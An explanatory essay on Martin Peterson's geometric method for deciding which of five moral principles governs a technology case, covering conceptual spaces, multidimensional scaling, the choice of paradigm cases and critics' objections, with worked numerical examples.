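# Martin Peterson's geometric method in "The Ethics of Technology"

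## The problem the method is meant to solve

The geometric method is a procedure in applied ethics for deciding which moral principle governs a particular case. The philosopher Martin Peterson set it out in his book *The Ethics of Technology: A Geometric Analysis of Five Moral Principles* (2017). He uses "case" to mean a situation of moral choice, which he usually presents as a short written description. He treats cases as points in a space, where the closer two points are, the more morally similar the cases are. Each principle has at least one paradigm case, which is so typical that there is little doubt the principle applies to it. Any other case falls under the principle whose paradigm case is nearest.

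An official must decide whether to ban an industrial solvent that causes cancer in animals and may cause it in humans. On Peterson's method, she asks whether her case is more like the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when managers ignored an engineer's unproven warning about a leaking seal, or more like, say, a choice between safety features for cars on a limited budget. If the launch is the closer match, she applies the precautionary principle, because the launch is a paradigm case for that principle. She does this without first asking whether utilitarianism is true.

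### What applied ethics asks

Philosophers disagree about what applied ethics is. Beauchamp (2003), in *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, counts the allocation of scarce medical resources, whistle-blowing and research on animals among its topics, and describes a broad usage of the term that leaves open what place general theories have in the field. *Moralens geometri* ("The Geometry of Morals"), a Swedish article by Peterson (2017), distinguishes applied from normative ethics more sharply, by the question each is about. Normative ethicists want to know which non-moral properties, if any, all right acts have in common. Applied ethicists want to know which acts in a concrete situation we have the strongest moral reasons to believe are right, given our limited and sometimes unreliable information. This second question is about what we have reason to believe, and someone might answer it well without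 learning what ultimately makes acts right.

Peterson objects to answering ethical questions about technology by choosing a general theory and applying it, because nobody knows with full certainty which criterion of rightness is correct. He accepts the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision method. Many utilitarians, for instance, hold that an act is right because it in fact has the best consequences. Since nobody can foresee all the actual consequences, they recommend maximising expected consequences, on the ground that in the long run this will do at least as well on average as any other method. But even if philosophers matched every possible criterion with a suitable decision method, the applied ethicist would have no way to tell which pair to use. Brendan Shea (2019), in a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, reports that Peterson also objects that general theories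 often fail to determine an answer in individual cases.

Ted Lockhart and others have proposed dealing with this uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the rival criteria and choosing the option with the highest expected moral value. This requires comparing amounts of moral value across theories, a difficulty that Peterson says Lockhart himself acknowledges. To take an invented example, suppose someone gives 60 per cent credence to a theory on which a certain lie is 5 units better than the truth, and 40 per cent to a theory on which the same lie is 10 units worse. If the units are equal, the expected value of lying, relative to telling the truth, is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, so she should tell the truth. But neither theory includes a rule for converting its units into the other's. If one unit on the second theory is worth only half a unit on the first, the expected value becomes 0.6 × 5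 − 0.4 × 5 = +1, and she should lie.

Peterson concludes that the approach is of no use to applied ethicists. That conclusion is somewhat hasty, since the example shows only that the calculation needs a further assumption, and his own method needs assumptions too. In effect, he replaces comparisons between theories with comparisons between cases, hoping that people are better at comparing cases.

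David DeGrazia, a philosopher at George Washington University, offers some independent support for leaving theory aside. He observes that even ethicists invoke ethical theories less often than one might expect. He sets out the structure of five articles he considers powerful and argues that good ethical arguments rest on a sturdy norm, usually one far more specific than a complete theory. Five chosen articles illustrate the claim but don't show how widely it holds. Still, they make it hard to insist that a serious moral argument must start from a complete theory.

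A follower of Mill or Kant can still object that one correct principle is all anyone needs. In a later article, *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?* (2020), the psychologist Steven Verheyen and Peterson concede that theories with a single principle are elegant, but reply that no such theory fits the way people compare cases. If people judged by the categorical imperative alone, they would rate all cases that satisfy it as fully alike, and as maximally unlike all cases that violate it, whereas the engineering students in their survey gave graded answers. But a utilitarian can answer that cases differ in how much utility is at stake, which would produce graded answers from one principle. The students' ratings are also evidence about what people think, which a defender of a single principle may regard as mistaken.

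### Two older methods

Peterson builds his alternative from parts of two existing approaches, neither of which satisfies him. One is casuistry, the practice of resolving a moral problem by comparing it with others whose answers are already clear. Casuistry has a long history in Catholic moral thought (Peterson calls it "the Catholic method" in his Swedish article), and its best-known modern defence is Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin's *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). It rests on the dictum from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* that we should treat like cases alike. Someone who thinks killing is wrong in one case and right in another must therefore explain the morally relevant difference between them. Peterson extends the dictum to degrees of likeness. On his view, we should treat two cases exactly alike if they are exactly alike, and only moderately differently if they are fairly alike.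 Cases can then be described as near to or far from each other.

Peterson relies heavily on Aristotle's dictum that like cases should be treated alike. In a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, Kristin Shrader-Frechette quotes the book's statement that the method "derives its normative force from the Aristotelian dictum". Strictly read, however, the dictum covers only cases that are alike in every morally relevant respect, and such pairs are rare. The method therefore needs a further premise, which Verheyen and Peterson state separately: if the prototype most similar to a case is a prototype for a given principle, one should analyse the case by that principle. Aristotle's dictum does not entail this. A case might be closer to the *Challenger* launch than to any other prototype and still be quite unlike it, so a person who treats like cases alike could consistently refuse to treat these two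 the same way.

Peterson rejects casuistry's hostility to principles. Casuists who hold the strong form of the view deny that there are any general principles for evaluating or comparing cases. According to Shea, Peterson objects that applied ethics needs "sharp and precise moral principles". He also thinks many of the Catholic Church's verdicts on particular cases are plainly wrong, especially on marriage and family planning, but he doesn't consider them an objection to the practice of comparing cases.

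He turns to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress for the principles. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, they use four mid-level principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good) and justice. Mid-level principles are more specific than a general ethical theory and more general than a verdict on a single case. Each holds only prima facie (at first sight). When a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life, autonomy favours letting her refuse and beneficence favours treating her. The doctor must first work out which principles are relevant and then weigh them against each other.

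Peterson objects mainly to that last step. In *Moralens geometri*, he writes that words like "weight" and "balance" suggest physical objects acted on by forces, and that it is hard to explain what they mean in moral philosophy. Anyone can use a pan balance to check which of two objects is heavier, but two doctors who disagree about whether autonomy outweighs beneficence in the transfusion case have no comparable procedure. Peterson infers that mid-level principles are often hard to apply in practice. He keeps domain-specific principles but gives up their prima facie status. Shea explains that, ideally, exactly one principle should determine what is right in a case, and the others should receive no weight. Which principle applies depends on the case's distance to the paradigm cases.

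### The five principles

Peterson proposes five principles for the ethics of technology. Verheyen and Peterson describe them as moral explanations of intuitions about prototype cases. Peterson starts from cases where the verdict seems clear and asks which principle best accounts for it. The set can be revised if someone finds cases that none of the five can plausibly handle, and critics have asked why there should be five. The table gives each principle's condition and one case from the appendix to Verheyen and Peterson's article.

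| Principle | A technological intervention is morally right only if … | Example case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | it yields a larger net surplus of benefits over costs, counting everyone affected, than every alternative does | On a limited budget, may US regulators put the most cost-effective car safety improvement ahead of costlier ones? |
| Precautionary | reasonable precautionary measures are taken to safeguard against non-negligible but uncertain threats | Was it right for Roger Boisjoly's superiors to ignore his unproven warning before the *Challenger* launch? |
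| Sustainability | it leads to no significant long-term depletion of natural, social or economic resources | Would it be right to ramp up biofuels, given a study finding that they could replace nearly a third of gasoline use by 2030? |
| Autonomy | it does not reduce the independence, self-governance or freedom of the people it affects | Is it right for China to censor the internet in ways that limit access to politically dissident information? |
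| Fairness | it does not lead to unfair inequalities among the people it affects | Is it right for SpaceX not to compensate the villagers who live two miles from its launchpad in Boca Chica, Texas? |

Each case description is 100 to 200 words long and contains the facts that are supposed to make one principle stand out. In the car case, every improvement prevents one statistical death a year, but the cost per life-year saved ranges from nothing for windshields with adhesive bonding to $450,000 for a dual braking system. Because the benefit is constant, cost is nearly the only thing left to consider. In the *Challenger* case, seven astronauts died. About six months before the launch, Boisjoly, an engineer at the company responsible for the fuel tank, had written that cold weather might cause a leak and a catastrophe, but he had no data to support this.

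All five conditions have the form "right only if", so violating one is enough to make an intervention wrong, but meeting it is not enough to make the intervention right. Each condition also applies only to the interventions that its principle covers. Without that restriction, all five would apply to every case, and the geometric method would not be needed to determine which principle applies. The cost-benefit principle is also worded so that if two options tie for the largest surplus, neither is right, because neither surplus is greater than that of every alternative. Peterson has elsewhere required only a surplus at least as large as that of every alternative, which removes the problem.

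Shrader-Frechette makes a more serious complaint about the wording. The principles contain what she calls weasel words: "reasonable" measures, "non-negligible" threats, "significant" depletion, "unfair" inequalities. Two people could agree that the precautionary principle governs a case but disagree about which measures are reasonable, and therefore about what to do. Peterson clarifies each principle in its own chapter, and distinguishes four versions of the precautionary principle alone, but Shea was not convinced that these chapters are as precise as the book promises. The complaint does identify a limit of the method, because we can use distances between cases to decide which principle to apply, but not how much precaution is reasonable once we apply it.

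### Concepts as regions

The geometry comes from Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Lund University. His theory of conceptual spaces is about how people represent and learn concepts. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors 2004) makes the general assumption that the smaller the distance between the representations of two objects, the more similar the objects are. Colour is the standard example. People perceive colours along three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), and in the resulting space orange lies closer to yellow than to blue. A single shade is a point in this space, and the concept *blue* is a region that includes navy, ice blue and everything between them.

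Gärdenfors uses the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes, the most representative members of a category, to explain where one region ends and the next begins. People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, and Gärdenfors and Williams, in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, cite evidence that they also recognise the robin as a bird more quickly. According to the theory, a child who has never learned a definition of "bird" still classifies a penguin correctly because it is more similar to crows and other typical birds than to typical fish. She needs only a few prototypes and a sense of similarity, which is how Gärdenfors explains why children learn new words so quickly.

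Assigning every point in a space to its nearest prototype divides the space into regions, forming what is called a Voronoi tessellation. Gärdenfors (2024), in *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, stresses that with ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance these regions are always convex, which means that if two points belong to a region, so does every point between them. To see why, let *p* and *q* be two prototypes. A point *x* is at least as close to *p* as to *q* when |*x* − *p*|² ≤ |*x* − *q*|². Expanding both sides and cancelling |*x*|² leaves 2*x*·(*q* − *p*) ≤ |*q*|² − |*p*|². This inequality is linear in *x*, so on a flat map the points that satisfy it form a half-plane, bounded by the straight line that runs halfway between *p* and *q* at right angles to the line joining them. A half-plane is convex. The region around *p* is the overlap of these half-planes, one for each rival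 prototype, and an overlap of convex sets is convex.

The result depends on the measure of distance. Gärdenfors and Williams point out that the regions need not be convex under Manhattan distance, which adds up the distances along each axis. The regions keep only a weaker property: every point between the prototype and a member of its region also belongs to the region.

For colours, convexity implies that no language has a single word meaning "green or orange", and Gärdenfors cites strong support for this from research on colour terms. Applied to ethics, convexity implies that when one principle governs two cases, it also governs every case between them, at least where each principle has a single paradigm case. The colour research is not evidence for or against this claim about ethics.

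Peterson extended this claim to morality. Gärdenfors's books of 2000 and 2014 are not concerned with ethics, as Verheyen and Peterson note, and he did not discuss whether moral principles could be regions in a space. Gert-Jan Lokhorst (2018), in a review of Peterson's book, also considered the application to the ethics of technology new. Peterson has less to build on than someone who studies colour. Hue, saturation and brightness are known dimensions of colour perception, and one can say in which of them two shades differ. There is no agreed list of the dimensions along which a rocket launch differs from an act of censorship, so Peterson has to start from people's judgments of how similar the two are.

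## How moral space is built and divided

Peterson sets out the method in four steps, which Lokhorst quotes from the book:

1. Find at least one paradigm case, which leaves little or no doubt about the right course of action and the reason for it.
2. For each paradigm case, identify the principle that best accounts for the moral analysis of it.
3. Compare all the cases, paradigmatic or not, for how similar they are to each other.
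4. Draw a Voronoi tessellation around the paradigm cases, so that every other case falls in the region of the paradigm case it most resembles.

The space itself comes from the comparisons in step 3.

### From cases to a table

Someone who wants to use the method collects short descriptions of several cases, takes them two at a time and asks how similar the two are from a moral point of view. She answers with a number. In the Swedish article, Peterson prints a table of such numbers for ten cases about technology, in which 0 means that two cases are fully alike and 7 that they have no moral similarity at all. (He also describes the scale as running from one to seven, but one of the averages is 0.9, which such a scale could not produce.)

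Ten cases give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and twenty would give 190. Each number in Peterson's table is an average over the 30 to 52 students who rated that pair, and two of the 45 are missing. The numbers for four of the cases are:

| | Case 1 | Case 5 | Case 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 5 | 3.1 | | |
| Case 7 | 3.2 | 0.9 | |
| Case 8 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

Case 1 is the *Challenger* launch. Cases 5 and 7 are the closest pair, while cases 4 and 5, at 4.8, are the furthest apart. Peterson stresses that these numbers express value judgments, and he does not claim to derive an "ought" from an "is". A reader who disagrees with the students' ratings can rate the pairs herself and continue from there. By entering one number for each pair, Peterson also assumes that the first case is as similar to the second as the second is to the first.

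### From the table to a map

On any map, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. The printed distances between cases 5, 7 and 8 break this rule, called the triangle inequality. Going from 7 to 8 through 5 gives 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4, but the direct distance is 4.4. No map with any number of dimensions can have exactly these distances.

This is the only such triple in the table, and the 2.5 may be a misprint, because for every other case that the students compared with both case 5 and case 7, the two distances differ by at most 0.4. But sincere judgments can produce the same pattern. Case A might resemble case B because both involve an untested danger, and resemble case C because both involve people too poor to move away, while B and C have little in common.

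Peterson writes that a fully correct representation of the 45 comparisons needs at most 44 dimensions. If the numbers were ordinary straight-line distances, nine would be enough, because ten points always fit in nine dimensions, just as two fit on a line and three in a plane. With cases 5, 7 and 8 as printed, however, 44 dimensions are not enough.

Nobody can picture nine dimensions, so Peterson reduces them to two or three by multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique that turns a table of pairwise dissimilarities into a map. He compares it to ordinary mapmaking. If someone measures the distances between ten remote cities along the Earth's curved surface and then draws the cities on flat paper, some distances on the paper will be wrong, just as most maps make Sweden, Canada and Russia look larger than they are. Scaling aims to keep such errors small. Many programs start with the cases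 in trial positions, compare the distances on the map with those in the table, and shift the points until no further shift improves the fit. Classical scaling, which Peterson used for his ten cases, computes the positions directly by matrix algebra.

Verheyen and Peterson explain how to measure the error that remains. Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the distance on the map between cases *i* and *j*, and let *f*(*s*ᵢⱼ) be the distance that their similarity rating calls for. The squared error for the pair is (*f*(*s*ᵢⱼ) − *d*ᵢⱼ)², and the sum of these errors over all pairs is the stress of the map. Researchers usually report a normalised version:

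stress-1 = √( Σ (*f*(*s*ᵢⱼ) − *d*ᵢⱼ)² / Σ *d*ᵢⱼ² )

A perfect fit has a stress of 0. Suppose a map shows only cases 5, 7 and 8, on a line with case 5 in the middle. In the table, the direct distance between cases 7 and 8 differs by 1.0 from the distance through case 5. If the map spreads this difference evenly over the three distances, they become 1.23, 2.83 and 4.07, each off by about 0.33. The squared errors add up to 0.33 and the squared distances to 26.1, so stress-1 is √(0.33 / 26.1), or about 0.11.

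Whether a stress-1 value is low depends on the number of cases and dimensions, because each extra dimension gives the points more room. Verheyen and Peterson therefore compared their maps of ten cases with maps made from random tables of the same size. For one group of students, stress-1 was 0.155 in two dimensions and 0.088 in three, while the random maps averaged 0.235 and 0.140.

The fit also depends on *f*. In interval scaling, which Verheyen and Peterson use, *f* can be any linear transformation, so the program may add a constant to every dissimilarity. Adding 1 to the numbers for cases 5, 7 and 8 gives 1.9, 3.5 and 5.4. Since 1.9 + 3.5 = 5.4, the three cases now fit on a line with no stress. But two cases that everyone rated 0, or fully alike, would end up some distance apart. Nonmetric scaling is looser still and is meant to preserve only the order of the dissimilarities. In *Ethics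 in the Gray Area* (2023), Peterson maps the same table by classical, metric and nonmetric scaling.

These choices can affect verdicts. Suppose cases 1 and 8 were paradigm cases for two different principles. In the table, case 5 is closer to case 8 (2.5) than to case 1 (3.1), so it falls under the principle for case 8. But a map that preserves the table's distances between cases 5 and 7 (0.9) and between cases 7 and 8 (4.4) must put case 5 at least 3.5 from case 8. If the map also preserves the distance of 3.1 between cases 5 and 1, case 5 falls under the principle for case 1 instead. The verdict should then follow the table, since similarity is supposed to decide which principle applies and the map only approximates the similarities.

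Peterson also assumes that moral similarity behaves like straight-line distance, though he grants that this isn't self-evident and that a different kind of distance is sometimes more suitable. The choice of distance can change which paradigm case is nearest. For a case at (0,0), a paradigm case at (2,2) is nearer in a straight line than one at (3,0), at 2.83 against 3. By Manhattan distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical distances, the one at (3,0) is nearer, at 3 against 4.

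According to the book, as quoted in Shrader-Frechette's review of *The Ethics of Technology*, the researcher identifies the dimensions of the map only after the table of distances exists, and it is up to her to propose a plausible interpretation. Similarity ratings determine at most how far apart the cases lie, and rotating, flipping or shifting the whole map changes none of those distances. An axis therefore has no meaning until someone looks at the cases towards either end and suggests what distinguishes them. Naming the axes does not affect which paradigm case is nearest to a given case.

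### Locating the paradigm cases

Let *c*(*p*) be the position of the paradigm case for principle *p*, and let *d* stand for distance. If each principle has one paradigm case, the region of *p* is

*R*(*p*) = { *x* : *d*(*x*, *c*(*p*)) < *d*(*x*, *c*(*q*)) for every principle *q* other than *p* }

This is the nearest-paradigm rule in symbols. Peterson takes for granted that no case is paradigmatic for more than one principle.

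Peterson allows two ways of finding *c*(*p*). The first is to choose the paradigm case ex ante, before the analysis begins. Shea explains in his review of *The Ethics of Technology* that this requires a sufficiently good direct reason to think the case is the most typical one for the principle. Peterson suggests that the *Challenger* launch qualifies because nearly all his students applied the precautionary principle to it. The second way is to compute the position ex post by averaging the positions of ordinary cases to which one is confident the principle applies. Peterson calls this average their centre of gravity.

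Choosing a paradigm case ex ante rather than ex post can change which principle applies to a new case. In an invented example, the paradigm case for the cost-benefit principle lies at (4,0) and a new case at (1.8,0), 2.2 away. Fixing the precautionary paradigm case ex ante at (0,0) puts it 1.8 from the new case, so the precautionary principle applies. Calculating it ex post as the average of three precautionary cases, at (0,0), (−2,0) and (−1,3), puts it at (−1,1). This is √(2.8² + 1²) = 2.97 from the new case, so the cost-benefit principle applies instead.

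Suppose she is then equally confident that the precautionary principle applies to a fourth case, at (3,0), and includes it in the average:

| Precautionary paradigm case | Position | Distance to new case | Governing principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | (0,0) | 1.8 | Precautionary |
| Ex post, three cases | (−1,1) | 2.97 | Cost-benefit |
| Ex post, four cases | (0,0.75) | 1.95 | Precautionary |

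The new case falls under the precautionary principle again, although nobody has changed their mind about it. The fourth case is 3.09 from the average it was used to calculate and 1 from the cost-benefit paradigm case, so the method assigns it to the cost-benefit principle, contrary to her original judgment. The book allows for this kind of movement, since Shrader-Frechette notes that a paradigm case may change as people apply its principle to new cases.

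An ex post paradigm case may also be just a point on the map, with no actual case behind it. No one has described a situation that lies at (−1,1), so no one can compare the new case with it directly. People must first place the new case on the map by comparing it with the cases already there. With ex ante paradigm cases, the map is optional, because a person can compare the new case with each paradigm case directly and pick the one she finds most similar.

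Distinguishing the two routes also helps with a complaint by Lokhorst. Just before the four steps, Peterson writes that we start with intuitions about nonparadigmatic cases, find the principles that best account for them, and then calculate the paradigm cases as averages. But step 1 starts with paradigm cases. Lokhorst proposes to reconcile the two passages by changing "nonparadigmatic" to "paradigmatic". This seems to be the wrong fix, because Peterson would then be calculating paradigm cases from other paradigm cases. The earlier passage makes good sense as a description of the ex post route, and the four steps as a description of the ex ante route. Lokhorst is still right that the steps do not fit the text they follow. On the ex post route, step 1 has to come after step 3, because there are no positions to average until the comparisons have produced a map.

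Peterson uses the same distinction to compare his method with reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's procedure of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases to each other until they agree. He says the ex ante route gives paradigm cases a privileged, foundational role. The ex post route is coherentist, in the sense that a paradigm case's position depends on the cases to which people have applied the principle in the past. He takes Rawls's method to be compatible only with the coherentist approach, and considers this the most important difference between the two methods.

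The ex post route gives a person less freedom than Rawls does, though. When the average contradicts her judgment about the case at (3,0), Rawls would let her keep the judgment and revise the principle. The calculation doesn't allow this. She has to accept the new verdict or change either her similarity ratings or her choice of starting cases, and the formula gives her no reason to prefer any of these options.

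### Similar in what respect?

Both routes rely on the question people are asked in step 3, which Shrader-Frechette thinks is incoherent. She follows the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued that calling two things similar means little unless one specifies in what respect. Two suitcases may seem alike to a passenger comparing destination tags but different to a pilot concerned with weight. Shrader-Frechette asks whether two cases are supposed to be similar with respect to fairness, consent to risk, beneficial consequences or catastrophic ones. Lokhorst quotes her with approval and adds more than a hundred virtues as candidates, including acceptance and zeal.

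She argues that if one person has catastrophes in mind and another has fairness, they are using the same label for different concepts, and there is little justification for averaging their answers. For example, suppose two people rate how far a new case is from three paradigm cases. The first gives distances of 1, 6 and 3, and the second gives 6, 1 and 3. The averages are 3.5, 3.5 and 3, so the third paradigm case comes out nearest, although neither person rated it nearest.

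In the book, Peterson responds by asking why we should think that people can accurately compare cases along dimensions fixed in advance. Shrader-Frechette replies that if they can't, he has no right to assume that they can compare cases reliably with no stated dimension. This inference is too quick, because people can often see that two faces are alike without being able to say whether the nose or the jaw makes them so. A judgment of overall similarity may therefore be easier than a judgment about one feature. But Peterson's question does not show that moral cases are like faces in this way.

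She also mistakenly sees a contradiction between his view that similarity depends on the nature of the cases and his treatment of "case" as a primitive concept. A primitive concept is one that a theory leaves undefined, but the theory can still describe what falls under it. Geometers, for example, can leave "point" undefined and still make many claims about points.

Peterson replied to his critics in 2018 that their objections to multidimensional scaling showed a lack of familiarity with a widely used technique, and he defended this position again in 2019. Researchers who use scaling often ask people how similar things are overall, without naming any respects, because they want to find out which respects people rely on. Naming them beforehand might limit the answers to those respects. Verheyen and Peterson write that participants need not put their considerations into words, because a researcher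 can work out the basis of their judgments from how the cases line up or cluster on the map. They did narrow their own question, asking students about similarity "from a moral point of view" and telling them to disregard accidental factual, physical and historical likenesses.

This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence. People can understand a question about overall moral similarity, and a survey can test whether they rely on roughly the same considerations.

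But the reply draws its support from fields that aim to describe. A psychologist who maps colours wants to know how people see them, so she is looking for whatever respects people use to compare them. Peterson wants the map to settle which principle someone ought to apply, so the respects have to matter morally. A low stress value is no evidence that they do, because a group of people who cared only about the nationality of the victims could rate every pair consistently and produce a map with hardly any stress.

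Peterson can say that such people make bad value judgments, since he holds that similarity ratings are value judgments. He then needs to explain how a person can tell that a rating is bad. If she doubts that two cases are as similar as she first thought, she would naturally look for a relevant difference, such as that the people at risk agreed to the risk in one case and not in the other. To do so, she has to name a respect in which she is comparing the cases, as Goodman demanded, and decide that it matters. None of the four steps explains how to do this.

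## How the method reaches a verdict when principles clash

When a case lies inside a single region, one principle decides it and the other four get no weight. By contrast, the British philosopher W. D. Ross's 1930 theory of prima facie duties lists seven duties, each valid only as long as no other duty overrules it. Ross held that an agent finds her actual duty by balancing all the duties that apply. Beauchamp and Childress ask the doctor in the transfusion case to do much the same. In her review of *The Ethics of Technology*, Shrader-Frechette calls Peterson's principles "ultima facie", meaning that their verdicts are final, and quotes his stipulation that they "cannot be overridden by other principles".

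Suppose the official with the solvent finds that her case falls under the precautionary principle. Doing nothing is then wrong, at least if the threat of cancer is non-negligible. But a ban and a rule requiring better ventilation might both be reasonable precautions, and the principle doesn't determine which to adopt. Even if the ban costs a hundred times as much, the cost-benefit principle can't be used against it, because that principle has no weight in this case.

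Meeting the principle's "right only if" condition also does not make either option right. To show that an option is right, and not only that others are wrong, Peterson needs a further premise, such as that an option is right if it meets every principle that applies to the case. He seems to rely on something like this, since he describes the five principles as "jointly sufficient" for analysing ethical issues about technology. With this premise, the official may choose either the ban or the ventilation rule.

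### Where more than one principle applies

Sharp boundaries between regions are a problem because they can put almost indistinguishable cases under different principles. If the paradigm case for the precautionary principle is at (0,0) and the one for the cost-benefit principle is at (4,0), the boundary crosses the horizontal axis at 2. A case at (1.99,0) then falls entirely under the precautionary principle and a case at (2.01,0) entirely under the cost-benefit principle. This fits badly with Peterson's extension of Aristotle's dictum, on which fairly similar cases should get only moderately different treatment.

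In his Swedish article, Peterson softens the boundaries between principles by holding that both principles apply when a case is exactly as far from one paradigm case as from another. Such ties occupy only a line on the map, but they are not that rare when the ratings are coarse. In the students' table, case 2 is an average of 2.5 from each of the two cases closest to it, cases 3 and 9. If those were paradigm cases for different principles, both principles would apply to case 2, and a change of 0.1 in either average would leave only one.

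Larger gray areas arise when a principle has several paradigm cases. According to Shea's review of *The Ethics of Technology*, Peterson allows this because a principle may have more than one interpretation or because we may be uncertain where an ex post paradigm case lies. Peterson regards all the paradigm cases for a principle as equally important. So if using one places a new case under the precautionary principle and using another places it under the cost-benefit principle, neither result takes priority.

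The earlier example of ex ante and ex post paradigm cases illustrates this if (0,0) and (−1,1) are both paradigm cases for the precautionary principle, rather than just one of them. The cost-benefit paradigm case is still at (4,0) and the new case at (1.8,0).

| Precautionary paradigm case used | Its distance to the new case | Distance of the cost-benefit paradigm case | Principle that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
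| (0,0) | 1.8 | 2.2 | Precautionary |
| (−1,1) | 2.97 | 2.2 | Cost-benefit |
| Whichever is nearer | 1.8 | 2.2 | Precautionary |

Drawing the boundaries separately for each precautionary paradigm case gives one verdict in favor of each principle, so the new case lies in a region where the principles overlap. This region runs from 1.4 to 2 on the horizontal axis. But if the new case is compared with all the paradigm cases at once, the nearest is the one at (0,0), and only the precautionary principle applies.

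Peterson's publications contain both rules. In the Swedish article he first tells the reader to go by the nearest paradigm case. Two pages later he prints a map with two precautionary paradigm cases and puts a case in the gray area because the two give different results. Verheyen and Peterson likewise start from the premise that the most similar prototype decides. Later they suggest drawing the boundaries once for every combination of prototypes, using one per principle each time, and treating the share of drawings in which a principle covers a case as a rough measure of how far it applies. With two prototypes for each of five principles, that makes 32 drawings. (These are different divisions of one map with all the cases on it. New maps made from only one case per principle were mostly unstable.)

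An extra precautionary paradigm case can have opposite effects under the two rules. Under the nearest-of-all rule, it can only enlarge the region where the precautionary principle applies. Under the rule about shares, it can make the principle apply less decisively to cases where it clearly applied before. If the second precautionary paradigm case is moved from (−1,1) to (−6,0), the first one, at (0,0), is 6 units from the second but only 4 from the cost-benefit paradigm case, so it falls in the gray area. Yet Peterson says that with a paradigm case we simply choose the principle for which it is paradigmatic, so the rule about shares would need an exception for paradigm cases.

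Shares also depend on how many paradigm cases someone lists. In the original example, the precautionary principle has a share of one half. Adding a third precautionary paradigm case at (0,0.2), hardly different from the first, raises the principle's share to two thirds, even though it tells us nothing new about the case at (1.8,0). Verheyen and Peterson call the measure rough, and it is probably too rough to determine how much each principle counts.

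### Partly right and partly wrong

Two principles that apply to the same case clash only when every option violates at least one of them. Each principle states a condition that an option must meet to be right ("right only if"). Read literally, the principles then make every option wrong, and the agent faces a moral dilemma.

According to the Swedish article, Peterson instead holds that when principles clash, two conclusive moral considerations oppose each other, and some acts are both right and wrong, though only to a certain degree. This is consistent with the five principles only if "right" in them means "entirely right". An option that violates an applicable principle is then not entirely right, but it may still be partly right, to a degree the principles do not determine.

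Peterson's example in the book is nuclear power. In a passage that Shrader-Frechette quotes, he writes that we should apply the precautionary principle to it because it is better to be safe than sorry, but that applying the cost-benefit principle also seems reasonable. Suppose that keeping a government's reactors running yields a larger surplus of benefits over costs than closing them, but that closing them is the only reasonable precaution against a meltdown. Closing the reactors then violates the cost-benefit principle and running them violates the precautionary principle, so each option is somewhat right and somewhat wrong. According to the book, the government may choose between them at random "as long as each of the conflicting principles gets its due".

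Shrader-Frechette disputes the economics, arguing that no nuclear plant has ever been cost-effective and that governments have had to subsidise 80 to 90 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity. If the cost-benefit principle also supports closing the reactors, the two principles don't clash. Subsidies alone don't show this, because the principle counts benefits to everyone affected, including any from lower emissions, and not just market revenue. Still, she is right that the example depends on an economic premise. The distances between cases can at most show that both principles apply, and whether they clash depends on the costs and dangers of the options.

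She also objects, more generally, that disagreement shows only that at least one side may be mistaken. Fossil-fuel companies appeal to costs and benefits, and climate scientists appeal to fairness, sustainability and precaution, but it doesn't follow that halting climate change and not halting it are both somewhat wrong.

Peterson can partly answer this. In his method, a case falls in a gray area when several principles apply to it, not merely when people appeal to different principles. If climate change lies far from every paradigm case for the cost-benefit principle, a company's appeal to it does not make the principle apply.

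However, the answer fails where the overlap arises because we don't know where a paradigm case is located. Suppose people disagree about which cases the precautionary principle covers, so that we can't tell whether its paradigm case lies at (0,0) or at (−1,1). If only one of these is its real location, then only one principle applies to the case at (1.8,0), and we don't know which. An act that meets the precautionary principle but violates the cost-benefit principle may then be entirely right or entirely wrong. Being unsure which it is gives us no reason to call the act half right. To act on that uncertainty, we would need something like Lockhart's probabilities, which Peterson thought were of no use to applied ethicists. His gradualist verdict is more plausible where a principle really has two equally good interpretations, because then no single map is correct.

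Verheyen and Peterson describe a case that raises a difficulty even for that version. They write that if the description of the *Challenger* launch included the costs of postponing it, the case would probably move into a gray area between the precautionary and cost-benefit principles. If the two principles then clashed, it would be partly right to ignore Boisjoly's warning. Peterson could accept this, but the launch was supposed to be a case with little doubt about the right course of action. There seems to be little doubt partly because the description leaves out the costs of postponing.

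### Degrees of rightness before and after the geometry

Peterson defended degrees of rightness before he published the geometric method. In *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013) he argued that the rightness of an act depends on several aspects that cannot be reduced to one another, such as total wellbeing and equality. As he summarises the theory in *Moral Rightness Comes in Degrees* (2022), rightness comes in degrees whenever no act is optimal in every aspect. In 2014 he and Rafaela Hillerbrand also argued that nuclear power is neither right nor wrong.

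In the introduction to *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023), Peterson illustrates the older theory with three acts that affect Alice and Bob:

| Act | Alice's wellbeing | Bob's wellbeing | Degree of rightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 1 | about 0.5 |
| B | 50 | 49 | 0.99 |
| C | 0 | 0 | about 0.5 |

A has the highest total and C is perfectly equal. B is best in neither respect but does well in both, so it is almost entirely right on Peterson's method. C is half right even though it leaves both people with nothing, which many readers will take as an objection to the theory.

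These degrees of rightness belong to acts, whereas the shares of maps measure how far a principle applies to a case. The geometric method needs a separate account of how right an act is, since distances between cases do not supply one. Adding up the shares of the principles an act meets would not work. Suppose each principle in the reactor case has a share of one half. Running the reactors and closing them would then score 0.5 each. Keeping only the newest reactors and spending heavily on safety might yield almost as large a surplus and leave only a small threat, but it would score 0 if it narrowly violated both principles. On the 2013 theory, a compromise of this kind can be the best option, like act B.

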